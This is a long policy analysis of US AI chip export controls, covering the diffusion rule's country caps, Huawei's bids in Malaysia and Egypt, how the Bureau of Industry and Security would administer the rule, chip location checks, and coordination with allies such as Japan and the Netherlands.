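Malaysia nearly became Huawei's first big foreign customer in 2025. In May, a deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, Bloomberg reported, and the trade ministry then said the project was private. The reversal came a week after the Trump administration warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules.

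In August 2026, Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government, according to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026). The bid included 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and 600 other chips, possibly including older 910Bs, for running them. If the deal went ahead, it would be the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascends. Huawei had spent more than a year trying and failing to sell to customers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026).

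Even if all 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid were 950s, they would come to about 16 million TPP, the same as 270 GB300s. That is well below the small-order exemption of 26.9 million TPP a year, so even with the caps in force, a single Egyptian buyer could have got more computing power from Nvidia than Huawei was offering. A shortage caused by a cap would therefore not explain Egypt's interest in the bid.

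Washington took the bid seriously anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that the State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Soon after the Chinese president's visit in September, Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). The budget looks small for that much power. 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 B300s, but at about $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy at most 25,000, with nothing left for the building. The money may cover only a first phase. Even 10,000 B300s, though, would give Egypt more than 30 times the computing power of Huawei's bid.

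The Malaysian government has since begun considering Huawei chips again. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards 910Cs for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit, about $494 million. As of September it had signed nothing, and the number of chips was unclear. At $20,000 each, the whole budget would buy about 24,700 chips. *The Closing Window to Win* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) cites a report that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 at running models, so those chips would be equivalent to about 15,000 H100s. At half the price, the budget would buy the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s, still less than Malaysia's basic cap, although commercial buyers might have used up the cap first.

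| Place | Huawei's sales or offers | American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2025 | 3,000 units announced, then disowned | No licence needed by most buyers |
| Malaysia, 2026 | 910Cs under consideration, number unknown | One data centre of 473 MW among many |
| Egypt, 2026 | Bid for 2,008 chips, at most 1,000 H100 equivalents | 200 MW centre planned |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Unsuccessful approaches in the Gulf | 70,000 GB300s authorised, about 265,000 H100 equivalents |

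Exact American sales to Egypt and Malaysia are not public, but the difference in scale is clear. If American chips fill even a tenth of the 473-megawatt site at Nusajaya, they will provide more computing power than Malaysia's national project could buy from Huawei at the prices above. The two Gulf approvals alone equal about 30% of Huawei's output for 2026. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that in June Huawei was still only considering sending Ascends to the region.

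Malaysia chose Huawei's older 910C. Huawei may find it easier to offer this chip abroad because Chinese customers are competing for the newer 950s. But the 910C depends on foreign memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust this year, so Malaysia could have trouble buying more later.

### What would a capped buyer have preferred?

If Malaysia had reached its cap, a company there would have compared an Ascend with whatever else it could still get, not simply with a B300. It could have rented chips in Japan or from an approved American operator in Johor, bought a small number under the exemption, or sought approval for itself.

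Approved operators had to give up advanced Chinese chips, so a company hoping for approval could have lost access to a much larger supply of American chips by buying a few thousand Ascends. The rule therefore gave such companies a strong reason to avoid Huawei, even though it gave some other buyers a reason to turn to it.

The buyers most likely to choose Huawei were those that could not get approved, or did not want to. Some operators already relied on Chinese networking equipment, which CSIS said would have been costly and technically complex to remove. Governments also had their own reasons. Malaysia's project, for example, is meant to give the country more control over national data, and renting from Microsoft would serve that purpose poorly. But this demand existed in 2026 without any cap. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов,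 2026) quotes one person familiar with the discussions as saying that Malaysia's government regards the decision as purely commercial.

The best evidence that buyers will accept weaker chips comes from China. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's there. Huawei has clearly filled part of the gap that American controls created. But Chinese companies faced something much closer to a ban than a cap, and their government wanted them to buy domestic chips such as Huawei's. Even so, leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia's chips. Companies in Brazil or Poland would have had more access to American chips and less political encouragement to give them up.

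A switch to Chinese chips would probably have lasted longer in software and staff skills than in the chips themselves. The world's stock of AI computing power grows so fast that chips bought in 2026 will be a small part of what a growing company needs by 2029, and the company can buy its next batch from another supplier. Staff who know CANN, and applications written for it, are harder to replace. Lu and Winter-Levy make a similar point about cloud services, where changing supplier means new infrastructure, software and training. Under the diffusion rule, an operator that later sought approval would also have had to write off its Ascend chips.

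### Relying on China without Chinese chips

Critics often discussed Huawei's chips together with Chinese cloud services, networks and models. Wilson Center researchers warned that quotas would create an opening for all of them. A country can depend on China for any of these, but a limit on American chips would affect each kind of dependence quite differently.

Cloud services are the closest to chips, but many cloud customers want storage, databases or a website, which need no AI chips. According to Tanner's *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia*, Tencent's cloud division is preparing its first group of data centres in the country. A chip cap would have had little to do with most of that business. A cap could push AI customers towards a Chinese cloud if American ones had no room left. But Chinese-owned clouds need a licence for advanced American chips. To serve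 the extra customers, they would have had to rent chips from somebody else or get Ascends from Huawei, and they would soon have met the same shortage.

The choice of networking equipment depends mainly on price and on what a country installed years ago. A Kenyan operator that cannot get enough Nvidia chips has no new reason to buy Huawei's routers. The rule's conditions for approval gave operators a reason to avoid Huawei's equipment, though an operator that found its old equipment too expensive to replace might have given up on approval and stayed under the cap.

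Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread even without caps. Lu and Winter-Levy report that in the weeks after its release DeepSeek became the most downloaded mobile app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India. Its users needed only a phone. A company can also run the model itself on Nvidia's chips. If the diffusion rule pushed users towards open models, it did so mainly through its controls on closed models' weights rather than the caps. A shortage of chips does make efficient models more attractive, whoever made them. Language may matter more. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4, although Lu and Winter-Levy are unsure how well the Chinese models handle them.

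A chip cap could therefore have directly increased sales of Ascend chips and, to some extent, the use of Chinese AI clouds. It could hardly have increased the spread of Chinese routers, and it would have had only a small effect on which models people chose. The success of DeepSeek's app is weak evidence of how many Ascend chips a capped country would have bought.

### Are caps safe while China has little to sell?

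Supporters of the caps could accept that Huawei would eventually have chips to export and still think the caps were safe in the meantime. CSIS, though critical of much of the rule, agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia "in the short term". The production figures for 2025 and 2026 do not contradict that, and the caps were due to run only until the end of 2027.

The critics worried about what would happen once China had more chips to export. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in May 2025 that the United States had a "closing window" in which to win the world market. It argued that once Chinese firms could make AI chips in competitive volumes, they would build data centres around the world and use the revenue and data to pull further ahead. Lu and Winter-Levy likewise wanted American companies to establish themselves before Chinese alternatives could scale up. These critics assumed,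 as the supporters did, that China had little to export yet, but they disagreed with the supporters about how long buyers would stay with their first supplier.

Epoch AI's projections suggest roughly when the caps would have become risky. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, enough to match the basic caps of 20 countries if it sold nothing at home. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, enough to match 240 to 360 basic caps. Nvidia would still be far ahead, with a 2028 output about seven times as large. But Huawei could then supply every country that wanted more than its cap without diverting much of its production.

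If Washington had renewed the same caps in 2028, they would have constrained buyers most at about the time Huawei had chips to offer them. The argument that Chinese chips would have filled the gap is much weaker for caps that ended or rose in 2027. While those caps applied, Huawei might have made a few politically useful sales, like the one it sought in Egypt, but it had too few chips to take over many countries' markets.

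It is uncertain whether a few early sales would have led to many later ones. Huawei evidently hopes so, and the State Department's reaction to a bid for 2,008 chips suggests that American officials fear it. Yet in Egypt, Washington could respond by helping American companies make a larger offer. Under the caps, it could have done the same through an approved operator like Microsoft, but an Egyptian company that wanted to own 20,000 GB300s would have needed its own approval or a larger cap for Egypt.

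The licence requirements of November 2026 may provide the best evidence yet. In September, Tanner reported in *Aolani and Nvidia to expand AI factory deployments across SEA* that Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, would work with Nvidia to build AI data centres, starting in Malaysia and the Philippines. BIS's new list includes Malaysia but not the Philippines. If licences are slow and Malaysian companies turn to Huawei while Philippine ones do not, critics will have their first direct evidence that American limits increase sales of Chinese chips.

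## Could the rule have been administered?

Licences for Malaysia may well be slow, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) averaged about two months per application in 2025. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have had to license large chip sales worldwide, keep a running count of sales to more than a hundred countries and supervise approved data centre operators. Even companies that liked the rule's security conditions, such as Anthropic and Microsoft, asked Washington to give BIS more money.

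### Who would have done what

| Task | Who would do it | Main information |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the buyer by headquarters and ultimate parent | The seller, then BIS if the sale needs a licence | Buyer's statements, company registers, intelligence |
| Count chips against the country's cap | BIS | TPP figures on licence applications |
| Approve operators | BIS, with other departments | Applications, customer lists, government assurances |
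| Check security and ratios | Outside assessors for security, BIS for ratios | Yearly certificates, the operator's own chip counts |
| Inspect sites | BIS officers, mostly based at embassies | Delivery records and access to the site |
| Act on breaches | BIS, and prosecutors for crimes | Reports, tips and inspections |

Sellers would have done most of the classifying, since many sales needed no licence. Trump administration officials disputed whether even this seemingly simple test had ever lapsed when BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied to Chinese-owned buyers, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Partly owned buyers are even harder to classify. BIS wrote a rule to stop companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, from buying through firms they partly own, but suspended it for a year in November 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained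 about the suspension in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

BIS relied heavily on paperwork to administer the exemption for small buyers. The yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, covered a buyer's purchases from all sellers together, but each seller knows only its own shipments. According to the text in AGORA, the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to email BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. Suppose a company bought 1,500 H100s from each of three sellers in the same month. BIS would have received three advance notices, and would have had to add them up to see that the total of 4,500 chips was well over the limit. If three subsidiaries of one parent had placed the orders instead, BIS would also have had to notice that they had the same owner.

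### An operator with a million chips

An American cloud company with universal status and the equivalent of a million H100s, or about 15.8 billion TPP, could have spread them as follows, with as many abroad as BIS would allow.

| Location | H100 equivalents | Share | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 50% | At least 50% |
| Norway and Japan | 250,000 | 25% | None of their own |
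| Malaysia | 70,000 | 7% | 7% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% | 7% |
| Brazil | 60,000 | 6% | 7% |
| UAE | 50,000 | 5% | 7% |
| All of tier 2 | 250,000 | 25% | 25% |

The company would have had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data centre. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which set out the conditions for validated end users and were still in the regulations in August 2026, add several other duties:

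- 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, for example from Malaysia to India;
- a report within 30 days of any theft, loss or tampering in transit;
- a count of chips at each facility twice a year, including those that had broken, moved or been resold;
- records that BIS could audit for five years.

The drafting was untidy. One part of the rule required operators to report their stock by 15 January and 15 July, and another by 1 February and 1 August. Read literally, the clause on chips installed at each facility left out sites in tier 2, presumably by mistake, since those were the ones BIS most needed to know about.

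If the company then retires 100,000 old chips in Texas, only 44% of its remaining 900,000 are at home, 28% are in tier 2, and Malaysia and India have 7.8% each. The company has crossed all three limits without sending any more chips abroad. BIS wrote that an operator "cannot transfer or install" more than its share, so the company might only have had to stop expanding abroad until it bought more chips for Texas. BIS did not say whether the company would have had to bring any chips back.

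BIS could have compared the foreign figures with shipping records. By the end of January 2025, exporters had special customs codes for shipments to approved operators, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025). But a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia does not pass through American customs, so BIS would have learned of it from the companies' twice-yearly reports. Chips delivered within the United States need no export paperwork, and without a reliable total for them, BIS could not have calculated any of the percentages.

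Administering the rule would have depended on the company's own count. This is less worrying for a firm like Microsoft, because BIS could revoke an operator's status in one country or worldwide, so a false count would put a very large business at risk. A small operator with one site and a secret Chinese customer would have much less to lose.

### Three orders for one cap

Chile was in tier 2, with a basic cap of 790 million TPP. Suppose three Chilean companies without approved status apply to buy H100s, and BIS takes the applications in order.

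| Buyer | H100s | TPP (millions) | Running total (millions) | Left under the cap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms company | 20,000 | 316 | 316 | 474 |
| Cloud company | 22,000 | 348 | 665 | 125 |
| Mining company | 15,000 | 237 | 902 | None, 112 over |

BIS would presume approval for the first two. That would leave room for about 7,900 chips for the mining company, roughly half of what it wanted. The rule does not specify whether BIS would license that part of the order or refuse the whole order. The mining company could still buy 1,700 chips under the exemption or rent from an approved operator, and Chile's government could ask for a larger cap.

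The order of approval would determine who got the chips, because BIS planned to count them when it granted a licence. If the mining company had simpler ownership and its application moved faster than the cloud company's, it would get all 15,000. The cloud company would then get only about 14,900 of the 22,000 it ordered. An honest buyer could lose about a third of its order because its review was slow, even if officials found nothing wrong.

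The number of chips licensed can also differ from the number delivered. Suppose the cloud company loses its financing after receiving 2,000 chips. Chile then has 22,000 H100s from these orders, less than half its cap, but the running total of licensed exports is still 665 million TPP, so the mining company can't get its full order. BIS did not explain whether the unused amount would become available again when the cloud company's licence expired.

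The number of chips approved for export can far exceed the number shipped. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If China had been under a cap counted by licences, those approvals would have filled it many times over, whether or not the chips arrived.

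A few orders might not have counted toward any cap. An Indian company building a data centre in Germany would have needed a licence, because its headquarters were in a tier 2 country. But BIS totalled licences by destination, and Germany had no cap.

### The agency's staff and budget

Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about $190 million in fiscal 2024, twice as much as in 2013, according to figures in a June 2025 GAO audit. Little of the growth reached licensing. More than half the new posts went to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign threats, and nearly all the others went to enforcement. The row on applications and the last two rows below include 2025 figures from the BIS *Annual Report to Congress*.

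| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Funded posts, whole agency | 403 (2013) | 585 (2024) |
| Posts in licensing and rule-writing | 217 (2013) | 218 (2024) |
| Posts in enforcement | 171 (2013) | 247 (2024) |
| Licence applications processed | 37,943 (2023) | 30,500 (2025) |
| Average processing time | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) |
| Checks on buyers and deliveries | 1,509 (2023) | 1,840 (2025) |

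About 9% of the funded posts were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. GAO also found that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016 and could not show how it had arrived at the numbers in its yearly budget requests.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications, but their officials had trouble getting information from BIS. BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that few of the departments' staff could open, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended refusing an application just to trigger a formal dispute, which would force BIS to share what it knew. Reviewers need those reports to find well-disguised front companies, and hiring more reviewers would not give them access.

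The 1,840 checks in 2025 spanned 73 countries and covered every kind of controlled product. BIS made only 54 of them before shipment. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the total, though the annual report does not include the number of officers.

An inspector could check a large data centre without counting every chip. In the example above, the cloud company's 70,000 H100s in Malaysia would fill about 8,750 servers, at eight chips each. If 5% of the servers were missing or fake, an inspector who checked 59 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing or fake server (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). If only 1% were, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. This works only if the inspector chooses the servers and can tell whether the owner has borrowed some for the visit. To detect borrowed servers, BIS would need serial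 numbers, but its guidelines asked operators for the quantities and types of their chips.

### Licence delays since 2025

BIS has since struggled to run a much narrower system, with no caps and no worldwide licence requirement. It put licence applications on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed its policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). In the first half of that year, licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days, according to industry data quoted in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

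Other departments normally have 30 days to comment on an application, and disagreements go to a committee and then to a more senior one. In a survey for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, exporters reported waits far longer than the official 38-day average for 2023, although many of them sold chips or chipmaking equipment. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some licences had been pending for one to two years by August 2026. Only 30% of the companies the Council surveyed thought BIS kept to its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

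Staff losses are one likely cause of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* attributes part of the delay to these losses and a more complicated caseload. Warren's letter gives a similar figure of about 20%, but for the whole Commerce Department, so it is unclear how many people BIS itself lost. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that several longtime BIS officials left during 2025.

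Most of the increase in the official average came under Biden, before the diffusion rule existed. The average was 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, but it had already reached 60 days in 2024, according to BIS's annual report. Warren and the business council both compare only 2023 with 2025, which makes the Trump administration look responsible for the slowdown.

The average probably understates the later delays because it includes only applications that BIS has finished with. If officials set the hardest ones aside, the figure hardly changes. BIS processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, so a surge in applications doesn't explain the delays. A 43-day government shutdown explains a small part of them. Warren also cited reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, was holding up applications by reviewing large numbers of documents himself. BIS says it has stopped "rubber-stamping"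 applications.

If the delays came mostly from politics and staff losses, they are weak evidence that the diffusion rule was too complicated to run. They do show that a rule's design can't protect exporters from a slow agency. Delays would have done more damage under the caps, because a waiting buyer could have lost its place to a competitor.

### How much work would the exemptions have removed?

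Supporters had a good answer to the worry about paperwork. BIS had designed the rule to streamline licensing for large and small orders, as Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion* describes. Most tier 1 buyers, small buyers and approved operators would not have needed a licence for each shipment. BIS also aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days.

The caps would also have limited the number of large licences. Orders just above the small-buyer exemption would be about 27 million TPP each, so 29 of them would nearly fill a country's basic cap. If a hundred countries filled their caps this way, BIS would have granted about 2,900 licences over three years. That is fewer than 1,000 a year, or about 3% of the number of applications it processed in 2025. The number of applications under the rule could have been several times higher, because buyers who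 had used up their exemption would have needed licences for smaller orders too, and some applicants would have been refused. Even so, the rule would have added only modestly to the agency's work.

A uniform rule can also make each case quicker to decide. An officer reviewing the Chilean orders would mainly have had to check who owned the buyer and how much of the cap was left. The US government made approvals for the Gulf depend on dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each approval separately.

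But the remaining applications would have been the difficult ones. An officer would still have had to decide whether a new cloud company in Santiago was a front, under a presumption that favored approval as long as the cap had room. Smugglers could also have kept their orders small enough for the exemption, and then no officer would have reviewed the sale beforehand unless a notice looked suspicious.

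Acting on breaches might have been harder still. BIS imposed or helped to obtain $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and it lists 162 indictments, up from 112. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. But BIS also needs to prevent further sales, not only punish past ones. According to Warren, it added no companies to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, compared with 465 in 2023. She cited a Reuters report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 firms already flagged as security risks.

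BIS could probably have managed the counting and the paperwork with somewhat more staff and better software. It would have been much less likely to spot well-hidden front companies or punish a large operator promptly. Revoking Amazon's or Microsoft's status would have disrupted thousands of innocent customers, so officials might have hesitated to do it except after a very serious breach.

### Chip location checks and registries

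Technology could take over some of the inspectors' work. In the simplest location check, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. A slow reply proves little, because networks cause delays, but officials would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped replying.

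Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server works better for detecting smuggling than for enforcing country caps. A chip that replies quickly to a server in Singapore could be in Singapore itself, in Johor in Malaysia or on a nearby Indonesian island, and the diffusion rule set a separate cap for each country. Location checks also can't show who is renting a chip.

The chip industry has reportedly given different answers in public and in private about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,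 Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). He said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it.

Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It is one of three chip security bills that could become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. The department could choose location signals or just periodic audits of the buyer's site.

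Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest owner could move evidence before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, and the department could still choose to make its visits random. But the objection is sound, because an owner should not be able to predict when inspectors will come, just as he should not be able to predict which servers they will check. Negotiators were expected to release the final text of the defence bill in December 2026.

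A registry would help track chips that stay where they should be. The diffusion rule required stock reports from approved operators but not from companies that bought under a country cap, although BIS could have made reporting a condition of their licences. A registry of each chip's serial number, owner and site would have covered both groups, and a later treaty might need something similar. Washington could also share parts of the registry with host governments such as Malaysia's, which has asked for importers' names.

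Another bill, H.R. 8289, would require BIS to report average and median processing times by country and product type, according to Congress Docket. BIS would also have to list every application pending for 90 days or more and give the reason for the delay. Congress would then see the unfinished applications that the current average leaves out.

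## Can one country set the rules for everyone?

A server full of Nvidia chips can travel from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. The seller, the buyer and the shipping company may all be Asian. BIS still claims the power to stop the sale, and without that power it could not have enforced the country caps.

### How BIS can control a chip made in Taiwan

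American export regulations cover goods outside the United States in three main cases:

- American goods remain under the regulations after they leave the country. A Malaysian company that sells an American-made server to a buyer in Indonesia is making a "re-export", which may need a US licence.
- Foreign goods come under the regulations if they contain more than a minimum share of controlled American parts.
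- Foreign goods also come under them if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. This is the foreign direct product rule.

An H100 chip made by TSMC falls under the foreign direct product rule. According to ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, this rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American equipment, which every leading chip factory has. BIS rewrote the version for advanced chips as part of the diffusion rule. In November 2026 it repealed most of the diffusion rule but kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-chip version, according to Morrison Foerster.

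A chip can be subject to American law without needing a licence for every sale. The table shows how the rules have applied since November 2026 to H100s made in Taiwan.

| Sale or transfer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| To a Malaysian company in Johor | Yes |
| To an American company's data centre in Johor | No, if the exporter files reports |
| From one Malaysian company to another | Yes |
| To a Norwegian company in Norway | No, unless it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies |
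| From that Norwegian company to a Malaysian one | Yes |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes |

BIS doesn't require a licence to send the chips to Norway, but it can regulate what a Norwegian operator does with them because they remain subject to American law worldwide. For the same reason, it can add a sixth country to its list without first extending its jurisdiction there.

Washington applies the same reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American rules, on the assumption that Huawei or its suppliers had used American technology to design or make them. Its claim to control these chips is much harder to enforce, and a year later Malaysia was again considering them for a government project.

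BIS has no police in Taiwan, so it relies on foreign companies' fear of losing American technology and customers, which can be very effective. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*, a CSIS study (Allen and Goldston, 2025), TSMC officially stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 to comply with US controls, and Huawei's revenue fell 23% between 2019 and 2021. But in October 2024 researchers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found parts made by TSMC. Reporters then found that TSMC had been supplying another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which passed the chips to Huawei. The foreign direct product rule gave BIS power over TSMC, but enforcement still depended on TSMC recognising front companies.

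### Where Washington depends on others

The United States is strongest in chip design. No company in an allied country sells competing chips on a scale similar to Nvidia's, so no ally could have undercut a US cap on chip sales to Malaysia by supplying its own. Only China could have tried, and it had few chips to spare.

Whether China gets more chips to spare depends heavily on other governments. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines need optical parts from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Japan sells other essential equipment. South Korea is the largest supplier of memory chips, the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies concludes that Washington cannot substantially slow China's progress without these countries.

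Allen and Goldston name five places that control chokepoints in the supply chain: the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. BIS put all five in tier 1. Whatever its reasons, this protected the cooperation BIS most needed. Poland and Switzerland could object to their lower tier, but they had much less cooperation to withhold.

Washington can also apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chips. It counted a chip as American if the factory that made it used American machines, which Allen and Goldston say covers effectively every chip. South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory came under the new controls, but could be exempted later if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. Washington can therefore use its unilateral power as a threat to bring about joint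 controls.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and each could object when another wanted an exception. Each member still had to enforce the lists itself. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had supplied the Soviet submarine programme with advanced machines for milling propellers. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan rewrote much of its export control law, which is the basis for its chip equipment controls today.

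CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is broader and much looser. Members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself which exports to license, and no other member can veto a sale.

Wassenaar would be a poor place to negotiate anything like the diffusion rule:

- Every member must agree before a new item goes on the lists, and Russia is a member. The European Commission says that Russia has blocked important controls on emerging technologies.
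- China is not a member. Neither is Taiwan, although it copies the lists into its own law.
- Members can usually add items only once a year, and the whole process can take up to three years.
- The founding document says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

The last of these would rule out country tiers even if Russia left. CNAS (2023) made a similar complaint about policy towards China, calling such regimes "country-agnostic" and too narrow for current technology. A three-year delay is also a serious problem for chips because a threshold could be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

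Some governments have tried an informal substitute known as "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded members put the same controls into their national laws without waiting for Russia to agree. The common list then applies only in the countries that take part, not across the wider membership.

CoCom is an attractive precedent because its members were allies with a common adversary. But a new CoCom would require its members to give up much more trade, because America's allies trade far more with China than CoCom's members did with the Soviet Union. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, and roughly 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to customers there in 2022, though some of those customers were companies like Apple that assemble products in China.

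### The agreement with Japan and the Netherlands

The most important recent joint control on chip technology came from a reported deal between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The other two governments agreed informally in January 2023 to adopt similar controls, and announced their plans in March.

Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch controls followed in September. In the meantime, Chinese companies stockpiled equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of it came from Japan and the Netherlands.

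The controls were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would still let Dutch and Japanese engineers help Chinese factories make advanced chips, although American engineers could not. He said neither country would blacklist particular Chinese companies, and firms in both could still sell parts to Chinese companies that wanted to build their own chipmaking machines.

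Neither government named China as the target. Dutch ministers called their policy "country-neutral", and Japan reportedly did not refuse applications by default. Both could therefore approve sales that BIS would have blocked. Not naming China also gave them some protection from retaliation, which was a reasonable concern because China's ambassador to The Hague had warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

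Even so, the agreement lasted and expanded. The Netherlands extended its controls in September 2024 and announced a further extension for April 2025, while Japan announced plans to control another 21 items. The United States could have tried to stop ASML's sales through the foreign direct product rule alone, but the Dutch government can see ASML's export papers, visit its factory and prosecute it under Dutch law. The 2023 controls were late and incomplete, but no other company could have supplied a substitute for ASML's most advanced machines.

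### What the allies' own laws allow

An ally might not copy an American control, either because it lacks the legal power or because it doesn't want to. Allen and Goldston studied the laws of the main chip-producing allies, and of China, to find out how much of the problem was a lack of legal power. The table gives their main findings as of March 2025.

| Government | Items outside the multilateral lists | Named buyers | Foreign-made goods |
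|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, on broad security and foreign policy grounds | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes, used for chipmaking equipment | Only through sanctions | No |
| Germany | Yes, used for chipmaking equipment | Only through sanctions | No |
| Japan | Yes, used for chipmaking equipment | Mainly buyers linked to weapons | No |
| South Korea | Probably, since August 2024, but not used for chips | Buyers under UN sanctions | No |
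| Taiwan | Yes, including some equipment for China | Yes, but more limited than the US | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, since December 2024 |

The European Union cannot itself impose uniform controls on chips. It can require its members to license exports of listed goods, but a member can approve every application. Members may also control other goods on grounds of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands used this power to control exports of its chipmaking equipment.

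US allies have no equivalent to the foreign direct product rule, which is a practical weakness. In 2019 Japan began requiring licences for exports to South Korea of several chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where Japan's export law did not apply. An American company that tried this with AI chips would still need a licence from BIS, because the chips would be products of American technology.

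Allen and Goldston concluded that the allies had most or all of the powers they needed to tighten controls on China, but often lacked the staff or the will to use them. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new laws. This is good evidence that governments can find the legal powers they need when they want to act, although a war in Europe is a stronger motive than American worries about chips.

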